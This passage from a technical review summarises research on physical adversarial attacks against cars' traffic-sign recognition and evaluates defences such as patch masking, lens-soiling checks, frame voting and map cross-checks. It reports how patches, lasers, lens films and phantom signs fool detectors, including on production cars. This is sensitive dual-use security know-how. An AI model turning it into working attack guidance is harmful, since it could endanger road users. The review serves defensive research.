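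### The five attacks compared

The driving results in the table are shares of all frames, except for TPatch, where they are shares of the best run of 50 frames. They can't be used to rank the attacks because the signs, models, distances and lighting differed.

| | SLAP | Infrared laser | Infrared film | TPatch | L-HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide | Hide; alter to any wrong sign | Hide; alter, also to a chosen sign | Hide, create, alter | Hide, create, alter |
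| Knowledge needed | Model's inner workings | Model's scores | Model's scores | Model's inner workings; same type of camera | Model's inner workings; same type of camera |
| Models tested | 2 detectors, 2 classifiers, 1 online service | 3 types of detector, 4 of classifier | 2 detectors, 5 classifiers | 3 detectors, 8 classifiers | 3 detectors, 8 classifiers |
| Cameras tested | 1 phone | 4 without infrared filter | 2 without infrared filter | 2 phones | 4 |
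| Highest speed | 15 km/h | 13 km/h | 30 km/h | 15 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Success at or near that speed | 77–100% | 80–100% | 84–98% | Hide 100%, create 96% | Hide 84%, create 52%, alter 32% |
| Main weakness | Fades above 300 lux | Strong sun; infrared filter | Strong daylight; infrared filter | Sound source beyond 5–6 m | Patch beyond 12 m; laser off target |
| Defence by the same team | Adversarial training: success down to 0.06–20% at 120 lux | Speckle check: finds 92–96% | Segmentation: success down to 25% | Sound shielding, untested | Random shutter, untested |

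In these tests, the teams recorded videos with phones, dashcams or separate camera modules and ran research models on them rather than a carmaker's own sign recognition, so no car braked or failed to brake because of an attack. Liu and colleagues came closest with a small robot that stops when it recognises a stop sign. Their attacks on it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

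## Tests on traffic-sign systems in production cars

Outsiders cannot inspect a carmaker's sign-recognition software, so researchers have to test a pattern by driving a car past it and watching the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently misled one commercial car in real driving. This was years before retroreflective patches fooled a Toyota and a Nissan in 2025. But a result from one car may not hold for any other, and for years hardly any researchers compared several cars.

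### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues presented the first large comparison at a security conference in 2025. They tested four cars but listed five models, including one they had not tested, so that readers could not link a result to a particular car. They estimate that their selection represents at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

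The team printed patterns from three published attacks, including the patch by Jia and colleagues (2022), and tested whether they disrupted the cars' recognition of stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The patterns had been generated using two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so the attacks could succeed only if the patterns also fooled the cars' own systems. The team ran all the tests on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, far brighter than in any physical test of the projector and infrared attacks.

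The team tried 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each. Two combinations worked, and they worked every time. Both affected the stop-sign function of the same car.

An attacker with no access to a car's software can therefore, in some cases, fool it reliably with a pattern taken from the academic literature. This success did not carry over to the other cars or to speed limit signs. The same kinds of attack had looked much stronger on research models.

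Three runs are enough to tell a combination that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, but not to distinguish much in between. A combination that works all three times could have a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, and one that fails all three times could have a rate as high as 63 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the overall pattern than for any single combination.

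### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars resisted some attacks because they store detected signs in memory, so the team tested how long a sign stayed registered. Three of the four cars kept a sign until it was no longer needed, for example until the car had passed the sign's location. The team calls this spatial memorization.

Spatial memory ties a detected sign to a place, whereas a timer drops it after a fixed period, such as the two seconds used in a research tracker. If a car stops 20 metres before a sign and a lorry blocks the view, a two-second timer runs out while the car waits, but a car with spatial memory still has the sign stored when it moves off. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where lorries, trees and glare often hide signs for a moment.

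Because the car remembers the signs it registers, an attacker can create a false sign by fooling the car briefly, but can hide a real one only by keeping the car from registering it at any point of the approach. This fits the earlier demonstration in which a Tesla kept braking for a stop sign that had already vanished from the screen.

However, memory can explain only why hiding attacks fail. When a pattern meant to create a false sign had no effect, there must be another cause, most likely poor transfer.

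### From single frames to a whole approach

A simple calculation shows how much memory can matter. Suppose a car registers a sign after one clear frame, and the approach lasts 30 frames, which is one second at 30 frames a second. Suppose also that each frame is independent of the others, like a separate throw of a die. A pattern that hides the sign in 93 per cent of frames then hides it for the whole approach with a probability of

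0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. A pattern that creates a false sign in only 10 per cent of frames makes the car register it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96 per cent. To hide a sign in half of all approaches, the attacker would need a success rate of 97.7 per cent per frame. A longer approach is harder still. From 50 metres away at 50 km/h, the camera takes 108 pictures, and the 93 per cent pattern would keep the sign hidden in about one approach in 2,500.

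Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the sign at almost the same size, in almost the same light and from almost the same angle. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The table shows how the result changes if the 30 frames fall into groups and the attack works on either all or none of the frames in each group.

| Frames per group | Independent chances | Sign stays hidden (93% per frame) | False sign registers (10% per frame) |
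|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11% | 96% |
| 5 | 6 | 65% | 47% |
| 15 | 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 30 | 1 | 93% | 10% |

Groups of only five frames, or a sixth of a second, are enough for the hiding attack to succeed more often than the creating one. The 11 and 96 per cent are therefore extremes, and the true figures for a given car depend on how similar its frames are.

If a hiding attack and a creating attack have the same success rate per frame, and one clear frame is enough to register a sign, hiding is at least as hard as creating, however much the results in different frames depend on each other. This is because hiding has to work in every frame, while creating has to work in only one. Wang and colleagues calculate that the gap between the two can reach at least 93.8 percentage points, and find that the usual frame-based success rates can differ by about 50 points from the rate for the system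 as a whole.

Their own metrics divide the approach into stretches of road and combine the success rates of the stretches. In essence, for hiding rates h and creating rates c:

hiding the sign throughout = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

creating a sign at least once = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Multiplying the rates for the stretches is a clear improvement on averaging over all frames. Suppose a pattern always hides a sign in the first two of three equal stretches and never in the last. The average is 67 per cent, but the product is zero, which is right for a car that registers the sign in the last stretch. However, multiplying assumes that the stretches are independent. A badly printed pattern or a low sun affects all the stretches of one approach, so the product can underestimate the chance of hiding the sign throughout.

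The assumption that one frame is enough matters at least as much. If a system requires six detections in a row, as the research tracker described earlier does, a false sign with an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing in each frame would register in only about one approach in 44,000. Requiring more evidence before registering a sign makes false signs less likely, but it also makes real signs easier to hide.

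In the simple calculation, a hiding attack also counts as failed if the car registers the sign late. A late reading does little harm with a speed limit, but a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time if its only clear frame of a stop sign comes ten metres before the line, even if it remembers the sign after that.

Within these limits, the calculation changes how some earlier results look. In the test of the laser-triggered patch at 50 km/h, the attack hid a sign in 84 per cent of frames and created one in 52 per cent. The approach lasted 25 frames, so a car would have had four frames in which to register and remember the real sign, and 13 in which to register the false one. Creating a sign might therefore be the more dangerous attack on a car with memory, despite its lower score. The Toyota and Nissan trials avoid this problem because the team counted whole runs, so the results already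 include the effect of any memory in those cars.

### False signs on two other systems

A later test of creating attacks on production cars had far more success. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, shares two researchers with the four-car study. The team used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that a detector detects as a sign. The team drove two production cars of different brands past the posters, ten times in each arrangement, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a remembered sign would have counted as a new success.

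The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97 per cent of runs, which would fit 29 successes in 30. A car is very unlikely to show a 5 km/h limit by accident, so a control test is less necessary here than for an attack that hides a sign.

Transfer between detectors probably made a larger difference than memory, though memory may have helped. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, one of the older attacks that Wang and colleagues had tried on their four cars succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on the detector used to design it. On seven other detectors, its success rate ranged from 0.5 to 20.4 per cent. The new posters averaged 82.7 per cent over the same eight detectors. Ma and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their patterns transfer so well.

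Part of the answer may be that people and detectors rely on different features. When the team removed the word from generated pictures of a stop sign, people still identified a stop sign in only 19 per cent of their answers, while the detector did so in 82 per cent of cases. With shape, colour, text and pattern all changed, the detector still found a stop sign in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for people.

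The posters are conspicuous to some people, as only 41 per cent of participants thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. The production-car tests took place only in sunshine and did not include false stop signs. The evidence for stop signs comes from research detectors, which accepted the poster in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 per cent at night. The team argues that a car that remembers detected signs would still register the stop sign on every night-time approach. This is plausible, but nobody tested it in a production car.

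No car in these trials is reported to have braked. In a simulator, however, a virtual car stopped for the new poster in all ten runs and for none of the older patterns. The team attributes this to distance, since the car has to detect a sign early enough to act on it. The detector recognised the new poster from 30 metres away but an older one from only about 15.

### Patches on realistic pictures

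Research results also fail to carry over because many tests use pictures that are too easy for the attacker. In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, built a benchmark of 14,651 real signs from street photographs. For each sign, their software tilts a digital patch to match the sign's angle and adjusts it to the light:

colour in the picture = contrast × patch colour + brightness

Colours run from 0 for black to 1 for white. On a shaded sign with a contrast of 0.3 and a brightness of 0.1, a white area of the patch becomes 0.4 and a black area 0.1, so the patch keeps less than a third of its original contrast. The team photographed 11 real signs in four scenes each, with and without patches, and chose the settings that best matched the photographs.

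The attacks were white-box and used one patch for each type of sign. The table shows the share of signs that three ordinary detectors missed or misread.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| Small | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| Medium | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Large | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing patches fail on most realistic images. This is true of the small and medium patches, even though the attacker knew everything about the detector, but not of the large ones, which caused errors on at least half of the signs. The large patches are about as big as those in several influential earlier studies, and anyone passing the sign would notice them.

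The team also gave the attacker little data, designing each patch from only five pictures. In a simpler version of the benchmark, with eleven broad groups of signs and 50 pictures for each, the small patch fooled the detectors on 28 to 39 per cent of the signs they had previously found. The increase in missed signs was 23 to 32 percentage points in the published table but 8 to 12 in the text. The benchmark therefore supports the conclusion that realistic conditions weaken patches considerably but don't make them harmless, which is more modest than the conclusion in its summary.

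The comparison with artificial pictures is more convincing. When the team put similar small patches on clean drawings of signs and pasted them onto photographs, the attack's success rate was 57 to 89 per cent, compared with 28 to 39 per cent in the realistic pictures. A high score on the drawings did not predict which signs would be vulnerable in the realistic pictures. Light mattered more than angle, and removing the adjustment for light raised the success rate by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN.

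REAP contains single pictures, so we can't use its rates directly in the calculation for a car approaching a sign. A detector that misses 30 per cent of signs may miss the same difficult signs in every frame and always detect the others.

Later results are mixed. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) tested six classifiers by moving a camera towards printed signs on a white wall, to simulate driving. None of the classifiers mistook the unaltered stop sign for the attacker's chosen sign. The altered signs worked less well than in the digital tests, and conspicuous changes worked better than faint ones. Faintness could explain the weak results in front of the camera, but not why the same changes had worked better digitally.

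By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports that patches designed on two detectors at once still work after printing, including in recordings of real scenes. Those tests used research detectors, and the older patches in the four-car study had also done well on research detectors before being tested on production cars.

*AdvScene* (2026) addresses a gap in both kinds of test. Designers already prepare a patch for many simulated angles, distances and light levels, but after it is put up, the patch stays the same while the camera's view of it changes. The method rebuilds a real place as a digital scene and moves a virtual camera through it, so researchers can test one fixed patch from many controlled positions. This could show where along an approach a patch fails, which matters for a car with memory. The method does not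 replace a test on a production car, because the car's software remains unknown.

### How much researchers have tested on the road

Few studies in this field test real vehicles. In their 2026 survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan examined 48 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on automated vehicles' cameras, lidars, radars and positioning systems. Only 15 included any real-world testing, and fewer covered varied weather and light. The researchers did not count production cars separately. "Real-world" can mean a research vehicle or a sensor outdoors, so the number of studies that tested a carmaker's complete system is probably well below 15.

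The researchers attribute the shortage mainly to cost and access. A road test needs a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car, and few university laboratories have all of these. Simulators are cheaper, but their developers built them to test driving functions rather than attacks. A realistic simulation of an infrared laser, for example, would have to model the weather, the camera's response to each wavelength and the point where the sensor saturates.

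Most of the studies test attacks on one sensor at a time, and only seven examine systems that combine several. None tracks a system while an attacker slowly degrades its performance over months. A film or a scratch could stay on a camera for that long, but each published test of either lasted only a single session.

The survey also shows why the four-car study is hard to compare with the rest of the literature. A test on a stored dataset can include thousands of pictures but leaves out the car's memory, while a road test includes that memory but may consist of three runs. The two methods can make up for each other's gaps only if researchers test the same pattern both ways.

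### Interference on public roads

A search of news reports found no case of anyone using an adversarial patch or an altered sign against cars in traffic. The search did not cover incident databases or court records, so it is weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

People have also interfered with automated cars by much simpler means. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, November 2026) described a man in Denver who pulls in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, surrounds them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. He had done so more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Waymo put its costs at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not bring charges because it saw no damage.

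The cones work because the cars recognise them correctly and treat the area behind them as closed. The attacker doesn't need to design a pattern, know anything about the software or hope that a pattern developed on one model will also fool another. An adversarial patch offers little advantage over a cone to someone who only wants to stop a car. It is more useful to an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed or to make a car keep going.

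Such an attack would also be hard to recognise. Both the Toyota and the Nissan sometimes failed to read the sign even without a patch, so a driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the display has no particular reason to suspect the sign. If the manufacturers collect data on these errors from their cars, they could look for many at one location. Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their findings, but their paper reports no replies.

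## Defences meant for many kinds of patch

GhostBusters rejects flat images, the DPR Shield darkens retroreflective patches, and infrared-attack detectors look for false colours or patterns. Each protects against one kind of attack, but a carmaker cannot know which kind its cars will face. Broader defences blank out parts of the picture, check the lens, or compare the camera's reading with earlier frames, other sensors or a map. How well they work depends on whether the interference is a film on the lens, a patch on a sign or an image that appears briefly.

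### Two rounds of masking

Covering a patch with a blank square would stop it from fooling a classifier, but the patch's position is unknown. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore tries the square in many positions. The defence is certified, which means that for some pictures there is a proof that no patch below a stated size changes the classifier's answer.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is 12 columns wide and the patch covers at most two of them. Four masks, each four columns wide, cover columns 1–4 (A), 4–7 (B), 7–10 (C) and 9–12 (D). They overlap just enough that at least one of them hides any two-column patch completely. The rule is

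mask width = largest patch width + largest step between masks − 1

which gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

An attacker now puts a patch on columns 5 and 6 that makes the classifier answer "cat". In the first round, the software applies one mask at a time. Only mask B hides the whole patch. The most common answer is "cat", so the software adds a second mask to test each answer other than "cat".

| First mask | Answer | With A added | With B added | With C added | With D added | Result |
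|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | fox | dog | fox | cat | Discarded |
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | Accepted |
| C | cat | – | – | – | – | Most common answer |
| D | cat | – | – | – | – | Most common answer |

PatchCleanser accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under every second mask the software adds. If no minority answer passes, it returns the most common answer. On a clean picture, the first-round answers normally all agree, so there is no second round.

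The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. One first-round mask always removes the patch and restores the right answer, so the first-round answers can never all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority answer always fails the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and restores the right answer. A right minority answer always passes, because its first mask has already removed the patch. This holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

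### What the certificate assumes

Checking the condition requires the true label, so researchers can certify pictures in a test set, but a car can't certify the sign in front of it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the right answer for 62.1 per cent of pictures against one square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The defence lowered accuracy on unpatched pictures only slightly, from 84.8 to 83.9 per cent.

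The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. Assuming too large a patch mainly lowers the share of pictures with a guarantee, which fell to 20.5 per cent for a patch half as wide and half as high as the picture.

The certified share also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a smaller test with 500 pictures, it was 68.2 per cent for a square patch covering 1 per cent of the picture. It fell to 49.8 per cent when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, and to 45.8 per cent for two such squares.

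The masks also have to be much larger than the patch. With the standard six mask positions in each direction, the rule above requires masks 64 pixels wide for a patch 32 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Each mask then hides 8 per cent of the picture. Two can hide 16 per cent, which may make a sign unrecognisable, though a dog usually remains recognisable.

Speed is another problem, since the most accurate version took 672 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres. A faster version took 79 milliseconds, but its certified share was only 44.3 per cent. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames or running the masked pictures in parallel. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the same masking to a network's intermediate results instead of the picture.

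Minority Reports, an older masking defence, raises an alarm but does not try to recover the right answer. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, it reached a certified share of up to 74.3 per cent on this easier task. An attacker can keep such a system permanently in alarm, which is a serious drawback for a driverless car but less serious when a driver can read the sign.

### Why masking fails on signs

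A mask over the first digit of a 35 mph sign leaves only the 5, so the sign could be 25, 35 or 45. Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on sign classifiers with two assumed patch sizes, using clean signs and signs with simulated infrared laser spots. The larger size could cover the spot, but the smaller was slightly narrower than it, so PatchCleanser's guarantee did not apply at that size. The table gives averages over four combinations of sign and model.

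| | Clean signs, smaller size | Clean signs, larger size | Infrared spots, smaller size | Infrared spots, larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without PatchCleanser | 95% | 95% | 29% | 29% |
| Correct with PatchCleanser | 82% | 66% | 4% | 4% |
| Correct and certified | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but "certified" | 13% | 29% | 54% | 71% |

Sato and colleagues summarise this as wrong certification in at least 33.5 per cent of cases. That figure averages the 13 per cent for clean signs and the 54 per cent for attacked ones, so it understates how often certification is wrong under attack. With the larger masks, the average is 50 per cent.

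These cases do not disprove the theorem. Xiang and colleagues' procedure certifies a picture only if it gets the *true* label under every pair of masks, whereas Sato and colleagues counted cases in which the masked pictures agreed on a wrong label. In one example, all 36 masked versions of a stop sign came out as "yield". But a car has no true label to check against, so it would accept such agreement as a reliable reading.

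Masking can cause the error it is meant to prevent. One model read every stop sign correctly despite the infrared spot, because the team had limited the spot's size. With PatchCleanser added, it read none correctly. The test was small (judging from the percentages, about 14 clean and 20 attacked pictures for each combination), but a drop from all to none is hard to attribute to chance.

Tsuruoka and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried PatchCleanser against their retroreflective patches. Accuracy on patched stop signs and speed limit signs was zero with or without the defence. On unpatched stop signs, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to zero. Accuracy on unpatched speed limit signs stayed at 100 per cent, but PatchCleanser could not certify any of them.

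The result under attack is a weak test of the guarantee, because Tsuruoka and colleagues used the defence's original settings. Those settings assume a patch that covers about 2 per cent of the picture, but the team allowed its own patches to cover about 6 to 12 per cent of the sign's box. Larger masks might have covered the patches, but they would also have hidden more of the sign. The failure on clean stop signs is stronger evidence against the defence, because it happened without any attack.

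### Masks against films and brief images

A lens film covers the whole picture, so a mask that covered the whole film would leave nothing to classify. A defender could instead treat the eight ovals of Zolfi and colleagues as eight separate patches. PatchCleanser can handle several patches by trying every combination of masks, but with eight masks and 36 positions, the first round alone would involve about 30 million combinations. A mask over an oval that tints a whole distant sign would also hide the sign.

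Like GhostBusters, a masked classifier can't check a sign that the detector has missed. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the masking method to pictures containing several kinds of object, but it still relies on masks that can cover the entire patch.

Masking doesn't help against a phantom either. A stop sign in an advertisement looks like a stop sign in every frame that shows it, so masking can only leave that reading unchanged or make it worse. PatchCleanser is therefore best suited to a small patch on an object that remains recognisable when partly covered, but a partly covered traffic sign is often unrecognisable.

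### Checks for a dirty or covered lens

Carmakers have a reason to check camera lenses even if there are no attacks. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) reports that natural obstructions such as dirt on the lens, graffiti and plants caused errors in 31.2 per cent of cases, compared with 34.7 per cent for artificial patches.

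Research on dirty lenses concentrates on the cameras around the outside of the car that help with parking. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of pictures from such cameras, notes that they are exposed to the weather, while the front camera sits behind the windscreen. Findings about dirty lenses may therefore not carry over to the front camera, which reads signs.

*SoildNet* (2019) divides each picture into 240 square tiles and labels each one clean, transparent or opaque, according to which class dominates it. It can therefore miss a small spot in a mostly clean tile. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) instead estimates how much of each tile the dirt covers, so it can register smaller amounts. Its output is meant to trigger a system that cleans the lens.

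A more recent study, *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), uses four classes:

| Class | What the camera's picture shows |
|---|---|
| Clear | No obstruction |
| Transparent | Altered colours or some blur, but lines and structures intact |
| Semi-transparent | Objects visibly deformed, for example by water drops or heavier dust |
| Opaque | Nothing visible behind the obstruction |

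By this definition, the printed ovals belong in the "transparent" class. At their usual opacity of 0.4, they change colours strongly but leave shapes intact. In a picture of the size *SoildNet* uses, the largest ovals would be about three tiles wide, so they could dominate a tile. The check would not need to find films much fainter than these, because such films hardly affect the detector.

A patch can meet the definition and still go undetected. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that transparent soiling is particularly hard to detect because the background still shows through. Networks trained on water, dust and mud may also not recognise smooth, coloured ovals as an obstruction. The dots used by Li and colleagues may each be too small to dominate a tile, but their resemblance to dust could help a dirt detector find them.

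A check could detect a film because the film stays in the same place while the scene moves. If the software averages thousands of frames, cars and signs blur into an even background, and a fixed tint remains. Suppose the average colour in one part of the picture is grey, (120, 120, 120). Behind a cyan film at an opacity of 0.4, it becomes (72, 152, 152), which should stand out from the area around it. At 0.04 it becomes about (115, 123, 123), which ordinary differences between road and sky could easily conceal. The check would take minutes or more, but this delay matters little for a film that stays on the lens for weeks.

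Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a small network on twelve simulated kinds of degradation to rate a camera's health from a single picture. As the degradation increased, the network gave a warning before a YOLOv8 detector failed, by an average of 0.47 units on the study's severity scale. This early warning is useful when dirt builds up gradually, but a film appears all at once, so the network would have to recognise it in its final state.

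The other attacks on the lens are harder for these checks to detect. A light-bending film can leave the picture sharp, so a dirt detector might well rate the picture as clear. A fine scratch shows up mainly when a headlight or reflection makes it appear as a streak.

Zolfi and colleagues ended their study by calling for anomaly detection or active sensor checks. An active check could involve shining a lamp of known colour through the lens and seeing whether the sensor records the expected colour. A search of preprints found no test of either idea against a printed film, though it may have missed one.

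A system that detects an obstruction can wash the lens and check again. Washing should remove dirt but not a firmly attached film, so an alarm that persists would be a reason to inspect the camera, although dried mud or a stone chip could also cause it. None of these checks can detect a patch on a sign or a phantom on a screen, because the lens is clean in both cases.

### Signs of a laser in the picture

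Light aimed at a camera can leave visible traces in the picture even when the lens is clean. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) summarises a study by Solanki, Amiri and colleagues of fixed laser patterns that need no constant adjustment. Some patterns put bright streaks across the picture, and others added neon-green circles. Both kinds made object recognition less accurate and interfered with combining camera and lidar data.

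Simple filters and colour analysis can find obvious traces, but fainter ones require methods that examine their geometry. The team combined statistical and geometric features in one detector, which ran in real time on a compact computer and was more than 90 per cent accurate.

That accuracy doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms on an ordinary journey. If half of the test pictures contain an attack, a detector that is 90 per cent accurate might miss a fifth of the attacks and raise no false alarms, or find every attack and flag a fifth of the clean pictures. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of frames, it would raise a false alarm about every three seconds at 30 frames a second. The software could wait for several alarms in a row, but that would delay its response to a real attack.

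The defence covers more than one laser pattern, so it is broader than a detector for a single attack, but it has no obvious use against an ordinary sticker or a phantom. Its colour analysis might react to the coloured ovals of a lens film, but the published results are only for lasers.

### Waiting for more frames

A sign doesn't normally change from one frame to the next, so software can compare several readings before it accepts one. This works well against random errors. Suppose a classifier misreads 30 per cent of frames, always as the same wrong sign, and the software takes a majority vote over five frames. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong in 16 per cent of cases. If a film or patch makes all five readings wrong whenever one is, the vote is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, the same as a single reading.

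Joshi and colleagues combined voting with three other steps:

- The software reduces each colour to 32 levels and smooths out isolated pixels.
- It softens the classifier's confidence scores so that they are less extreme.
- It compares two cameras and uses the reading of the more certain one.

Together, these steps lowered the attack success rate from 37.4 to 18.2 per cent. The tests used altered recordings of signs and traffic lights, plus a small check with 15 scenes captured again by a camera. The result does not establish how much of the improvement comes from voting.

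The first step would probably do little against a lens film. With 32 levels, each level spans eight of the original 256 values. A cyan film at an opacity of 0.4 lowers a stop sign's red value from 200 to 120, a drop of ten levels. The ovals are also far too large for the smoothing to remove.

Software can reject a brief image by waiting before it accepts a sign, but this also delays the reading of every real sign. To reject a stop sign that appears for half a second, or 15 frames, the software must require at least 16 detections in a row. That takes 0.53 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres. An attacker could respond by showing the sign for longer, but the driver would then be more likely to notice it.

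A rule that stops split-second attacks can make a lens film more dangerous because of the delay it adds. The delay is acceptable if the system first detects a real sign at 50 metres. But if a film has delayed the first detection until 20 metres, the car must start braking within 0.43 seconds, and the rule takes longer than that.

It also makes real signs easier to miss. If a detector finds a sign in 95 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, it will find the sign in all six frames of a given six-frame run 74 per cent of the time, but in all 16 frames of a 16-frame run only 44 per cent of the time.

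Joshi and colleagues used a milder rule, and only for objects more than 100 metres away. The system had to be at least 70 per cent confident and detect the object in three consecutive frames. This reduced false detections caused by errors in estimating positions by 41 per cent, and the system still found 94 per cent of real objects. At that distance, a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. The rule does not apply to a phantom near the car, where a false sign is most likely to cause sudden braking.

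### Comparing cameras and other sensors

A second camera helps most when the attacker has altered only one lens. The two cameras in Joshi and colleagues' system look ahead, one with a view 50 degrees wide and the other with a narrower view that reaches farther. To decide which to trust, the software calculates the entropy of each reading, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

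where each p is the probability of one label. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. The software uses the first reading because its entropy is lower.

Selecting the result with the higher confidence is a good choice if the interference lowers confidence, as rain or glare often does. But many attacks are designed to produce a wrong result with high confidence. If the camera behind a film detects a speed limit with 90 per cent confidence and the clean camera detects a stop sign with 60 per cent, the rule selects the speed limit. Treating the disagreement as a warning would be safer.

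Such warnings would also occur without an attack, because the cameras don't always see the same things. A sign four metres to the side leaves the 25-degree view when it is about 18 metres ahead, but stays in the 50-degree view until about 9 metres. The software would have to calculate where each camera should see the sign before counting a missing detection as suspicious.

Two cameras offer much less protection against a phantom or a patch on the sign, because both cameras record it. Radar and lidar can help with a projected pedestrian, but not with reading a sign. An attacker who also sends false signals to the lidar might make both the camera and the lidar detect an object that isn't there.

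The comparison also depends on timing. If the lidar data arrives a tenth of a second late, a car at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 metres, and the two sensors no longer show the same scene. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* shows that an attacker can exploit such delays in the car's network. Its defence, AION, learns how camera and lidar data normally change together and scores how far they are out of sync. This protects the comparison against timing attacks, but a film or patch can work without disturbing the timing.

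### Checking signs against a map

A stored map can help against all three kinds of interference. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the system can warn the driver even when a film has hidden the sign from the camera. The system can also flag a speed limit that a patch has altered, or a stop sign that appears on a billboard where the map has none. This defence needs an accurate position and an up-to-date map, but it doesn't depend on how the attack works.

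Few carmakers appear to use maps in this way. Tsuruoka and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 of 13 major manufacturers relied only on cameras to recognise traffic signs. They consider a map-based defence impractical because detailed maps are expensive to maintain, cover limited areas, and lack temporary signs. These are strong objections to replacing the camera with a map, but a car could still use a less detailed map to check the camera's readings of permanent signs.

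Outdated map entries would cause most of the disagreements. Suppose a car passes 200 signs a day, 1 per cent of the map's entries are wrong, and one sign in a million is under attack. The map and the camera would then disagree about twice a day because of the map and about once in 5,000 days because of an attack, or 10,000 harmless disagreements for each attack.

The system therefore can't treat every disagreement between the map and the camera as an attack. Always following the map would be dangerous because the system would miss lower speed limits at new roadworks, while always following the camera would remove the map's protection. For speed limits, the system could display the lower of the two values, which may be too slow but is rarely dangerous if it is only displayed. A stop sign that is on the map but not detected by the camera is harder to handle, because the authorities may have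 removed it, and braking there could surprise the driver behind. A warning is less risky than automatic braking, but a driver who receives two false warnings a day may soon start to ignore them.
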